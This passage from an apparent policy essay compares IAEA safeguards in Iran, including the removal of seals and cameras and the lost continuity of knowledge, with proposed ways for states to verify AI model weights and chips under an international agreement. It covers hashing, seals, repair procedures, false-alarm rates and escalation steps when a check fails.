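A seal shows tampering but does not prevent it. In August 2005, Iran notified the IAEA that it would resume converting uranium, and then removed the agency's seals. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* recounts that the IAEA's board held an emergency meeting within days and found Iran in noncompliance in September. Iran removed more seals in January 2006, this time at its Natanz enrichment facility, and the board referred the case to the UN Security Council in February. The seals gave other governments clear evidence,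 but the response was up to those governments.

### Iran after the removal of the cameras

Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary safeguards agreement required, including cameras in workshops that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran stopped carrying out the agreement's monitoring measures in February 2021 but let the equipment keep running. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seal, and inspectors serviced the equipment every three months. The IAEA hoped to use the recordings to reconstruct the activity it had missed if Iran returned to the agreement.

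In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data, leaving a gap in the record. Iran allowed replacement cameras in December, but the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

On June 8, 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove the extra equipment. Within three days, inspectors had taken down 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter, and stored them under seal. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reports that the order did not cover about 40 other cameras that Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement required. The IAEA said it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within three to four weeks.

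By September, more than 12 weeks had passed. In another report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the IAEA said it would now need all of Iran's records, additional inspections and a check of the stored recordings. Even if all of these were complete and accurate, it expected considerable difficulty confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had. In May 2025, the IAEA (2025) concluded that it could never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, certain centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

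The agency knew more about the enriched uranium itself, because inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured what they produced. They lost that access in June 2025. On June 12, the board found Iran in noncompliance again, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

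In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors went to the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran that autumn, but not to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reported in November that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, and by then it had not seen the material for five months. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on November 20.

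The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) gives a last estimate of the stockpile, dating from the day the bombing began in 2025, of 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that 440.9 kg. The agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite images had shown vehicles regularly at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it, but not what they carried.

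The IAEA's board demanded access from Iran in June 2026 but did not go to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). In September, the board reported Iran to the Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

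The IAEA's latest report is from November 13. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks, but says it will meet its obligations once conditions permit, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA says it could resume work at short notice and has suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return. The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

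Inspectors removed the monitoring equipment in 2022 because Iran told them to, not because it had failed. If inspectors regain access, they can weigh and analyse whatever uranium they find, but they cannot retrospectively count the centrifuges Iran made while nobody was monitoring production. Shortly before the bombing, The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025) reported that diplomats expected any new deal to require a baseline, a complete account of Iran's nuclear programme, even though some of the gaps had lasted too long to fill.

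### The same steps for weights

Most parts of the procedure have a counterpart on declared inference hardware:

| Nuclear safeguards | Declared inference hardware |
|---|---|
| First measurement | Hash of the approved weights in the chip's memory |
| Seal on a container | Attested lock on the weights, and physical seals on racks and cables |
| Log of an electronic seal | Log of model loads, permission changes and resets |
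| Camera | Cameras in the server hall, and taps on the network links |
| Checking a seal | Checking the lock's signed report and the log |
| Measuring again | Hashing the weights again, or wiping the memory and reloading it |

Until manufacturers build the memory lock described earlier, a verifier would have to combine frequent hashing with physical seals. Hashing can detect changes to the weights, including changes made by software that a seal would miss, but the verifier needs seals to detect whether someone has opened the server.

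Seals would go wherever someone could add, remove or bypass hardware. A fibre-optic loop could run through the handles of every server in a rack, so that nobody could pull one out without opening the loop. Other seals could hold network cables in their sockets, close off unused ports and protect the boxes that contain the network taps. Electronic seals would work best because they record when they are opened and closed. If a rack was open for two minutes, someone could have changed a cable but probably could not have replaced eight GPUs.

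The number of seals would be large by nuclear standards. The 20.2 million frontier AI chips counted by Epoch AI would fill about 280,000 racks of 72. Two seals per rack would require about 560,000 seals, 20 times as many as the IAEA verified in 2021. Inspectors could check a random sample, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes. The draft also suggests that the verifier install sensors to detect suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. To protect the prover's secrets, these sensors would transmit only an alarm.

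Cameras could also expose secrets, and the arrangement Iran accepted from 2021 to 2022 offers a partial solution. The prover could keep the footage on site under the verifier's seal, and the camera would send the verifier only hashes of it, as the network taps do. The prover could still lose or withhold the footage, so the agreement should treat missing footage as a failed check.

Weight attestation can also adopt the IAEA's practice of using two different devices. A single attack can defeat signed reports from both a server's CPU and its GPU, as TEE.fail did. A signed report is much less likely to fail together with a fibre-optic seal, or with recomputation on the verifier's own computer. *Verification for International AI Governance* justifies such combinations on the ground that every verification tool is imperfect. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026)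 also treats verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

### Where weights differ from uranium

If someone takes 25 kg of uranium from a store, the store has 25 kg less. Inspectors use this to check a state's accounts:

expected stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures

IAEA inspectors compare the nuclear material a facility declares with what they measure, and any shortfall needs an explanation. Model weights cannot be accounted for this way, because copying them leaves the original and its hash unchanged. A seal on the approved weights therefore cannot show that nobody has copied them to another building, and counting the declared models cannot reveal an undeclared copy.

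Chips are more like uranium than model weights are, because a chip can be in only one building at a time and can do only a limited amount of work in an hour. The ledger of chip-hours that Scher and Thiergart described is therefore closer to nuclear accounting than a register of hashes is. Physical seals are also more useful for tracking chips than for protecting the data inside them.

Model weights are much easier to remeasure than nuclear material. The IAEA needs seals partly because remeasuring uranium takes days and still leaves some error, whereas a GPU can hash its share of a terabyte model in seconds with an exact result. A verifier could therefore request a new hash every hour instead of relying on a seal to keep the last one valid for months. But the prover owns the hardware that does the measuring. IAEA inspectors bring their own instruments or seal the ones they leave behind, so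 a verifier of weights should put its best seals on whatever hardware computes and signs the hash.

After a gap in the record, inspectors can also erase a server's memory and reload the approved model, which returns the server to a known state regardless of what it did during the gap. Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent. But the wipe does not erase a model that someone trained during the gap and copied elsewhere. Working out what the chips computed would be as difficult as counting Iran's unrecorded centrifuges, unless the network taps had kept running.

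Gaps would also have to be much shorter. The IAEA sets its one-month goal according to roughly how long a state would need to turn the material into a bomb. The corresponding time for a data center is how long its chips would need to reach MIRI's threshold of 10^24 operations. For 10,000 GPUs, each running at 40% of 10^15 operations per second, this is

10^24 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

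With 100,000 GPUs, it is about seven hours, so the three to four weeks that the IAEA allowed for reinstalling its cameras in 2022 would be far too long. Monitoring equipment at a large AI site would need on-site spares and an agreed rule that the chips stop running if the equipment stops working.

Repairs are the main practical difficulty. A sealed drum of uranium can stand untouched for years, but servers need new fans, cables, memory and GPUs. Suppose technicians have to open one server in 1,000 each day. With eight GPUs per server, Epoch AI's count would imply about 2,500 openings a day. If an inspector spent an hour on each, this would take about 520 inspectors, nearly twice the IAEA's 280.

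Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel presents a smaller version of this problem. It will need seals applied and removed about once a day for several decades, which would be onerous if an inspector had to attend every time. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* considers seals that the operator could apply, check and remove with the IAEA's approval.

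Data centers could use the same approach for routine repairs. A technician would request permission, open an electronic seal in front of a camera, replace the part with one from a sealed store and close the seal. The server would have to pass a new hash check before returning to service. Inspectors would review a sample of these repairs and examine some of the removed parts. This is weaker than having an inspector present, because the operator could rehearse a way to deceive the camera. A sensible rule would reserve it for parts such as fans and power supplies, and require an inspector for anything that stores data or signs reports.

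### When a check fails

A failed check may have an innocent cause. A memory error can change a hash, a software update can rearrange the weights, and a careless technician can break a seal. The damage at Karaj shows that the record can be harmed in the same way whether or not the cause is innocent. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling cheating from malfunction the attribution problem. The agreement will quickly collapse if governments treat every fault as a violation, but cheating becomes safe if they accept every excuse. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

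Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that a site is cheating. In any month, a cheating site has a 50% chance of producing an unexplained mismatch, and an honest site has a 5% chance. After one mismatch, the probability of cheating is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%

so the site is probably honest. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also fails, the probability rises to about 50%, and after a third it is about 91%. Repeating the same check would not help much, because a faulty machine will probably fail it again. The follow-up should use different evidence, such as the seal's log or a recomputation of the server's answers.

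The parties also need to know how often honest sites set off false alarms. Cankaya calls for tests that identify common false alarms and their causes before the system goes into use. If a trial found that honest sites of a given size averaged two unexplained mismatches a month, and the mismatches occurred independently, such a site would have eight or more in about one month in 900. Eight might be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. A cheater could hide a few violations below that number, so the trigger should be lower for events that are harder to explain, such as a broken seal and a changed hash on the same server.

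Despite these errors, checks can deter the covert adversary that Shavit assumed, which cheats only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya cites a simple condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. Even weak checks can reach that level if the verifier repeats them often, as with the random roll calls of GPUs.

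Plausible excuses weaken this deterrent. If a state has a 50% chance of detection but can explain away four out of five detections as malfunctions, its chance of being caught without an excuse is only 10%. Deterrence may also fail if a government expects a secret model to give it a decisive advantage, because the gain might outweigh any penalty. The threat of detection also does nothing to deter a state that no longer cares about secrecy, as when Iran openly ended the extra monitoring.

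To stop a cheater from hiding behind malfunctions, Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft leaves the steps open and asks what nuclear, chemical and biological verification could teach. One possible sequence would be:

1. Within an hour, the operator saves a sealed copy of the altered memory, sends the verifier its hash and reloads the approved weights. If the damage is confined to a few blocks and fits the known error rate, the case ends there.
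2. Within a day, the operator discloses the server's load log, its seal records and the camera footage for the period in question.
3. Within three days, both sides' computers examine the saved memory and re-run a sample of the server's recorded work in an isolated room.
4. Within a week, inspectors remove the server under seal, and engineers from both sides take it apart.
5. Within a month, a joint body decides whether the cause was a fault or a violation.

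The sealed copy matters because reloading the weights limits the harm from an alteration but also destroys the evidence of how it happened. The order of the steps protects the prover, since each step reveals more about its business and users than the one before. A verifier should not be able to demand the later steps out of curiosity. Fixed triggers and a yearly limit on investigations that find nothing would discourage verifiers from investigating just to learn the prover's secrets.

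The prover could still refuse to take the next step. The IAEA's board took about six months to refer Iran to the Security Council after Iran broke seals in 2005, and 15 months to report it there after the noncompliance finding of June 2025. In 15 months, a site with 10,000 GPUs could perform almost 160 times the operations in MIRI's threshold. An AI agreement would therefore have to count a missed deadline as a failed check and impose a consequence without another vote, such as shutting down the site. If the prover refused that as well, a rival state with its own data centers could suspend its own obligations, a kind of response the IAEA does not have.
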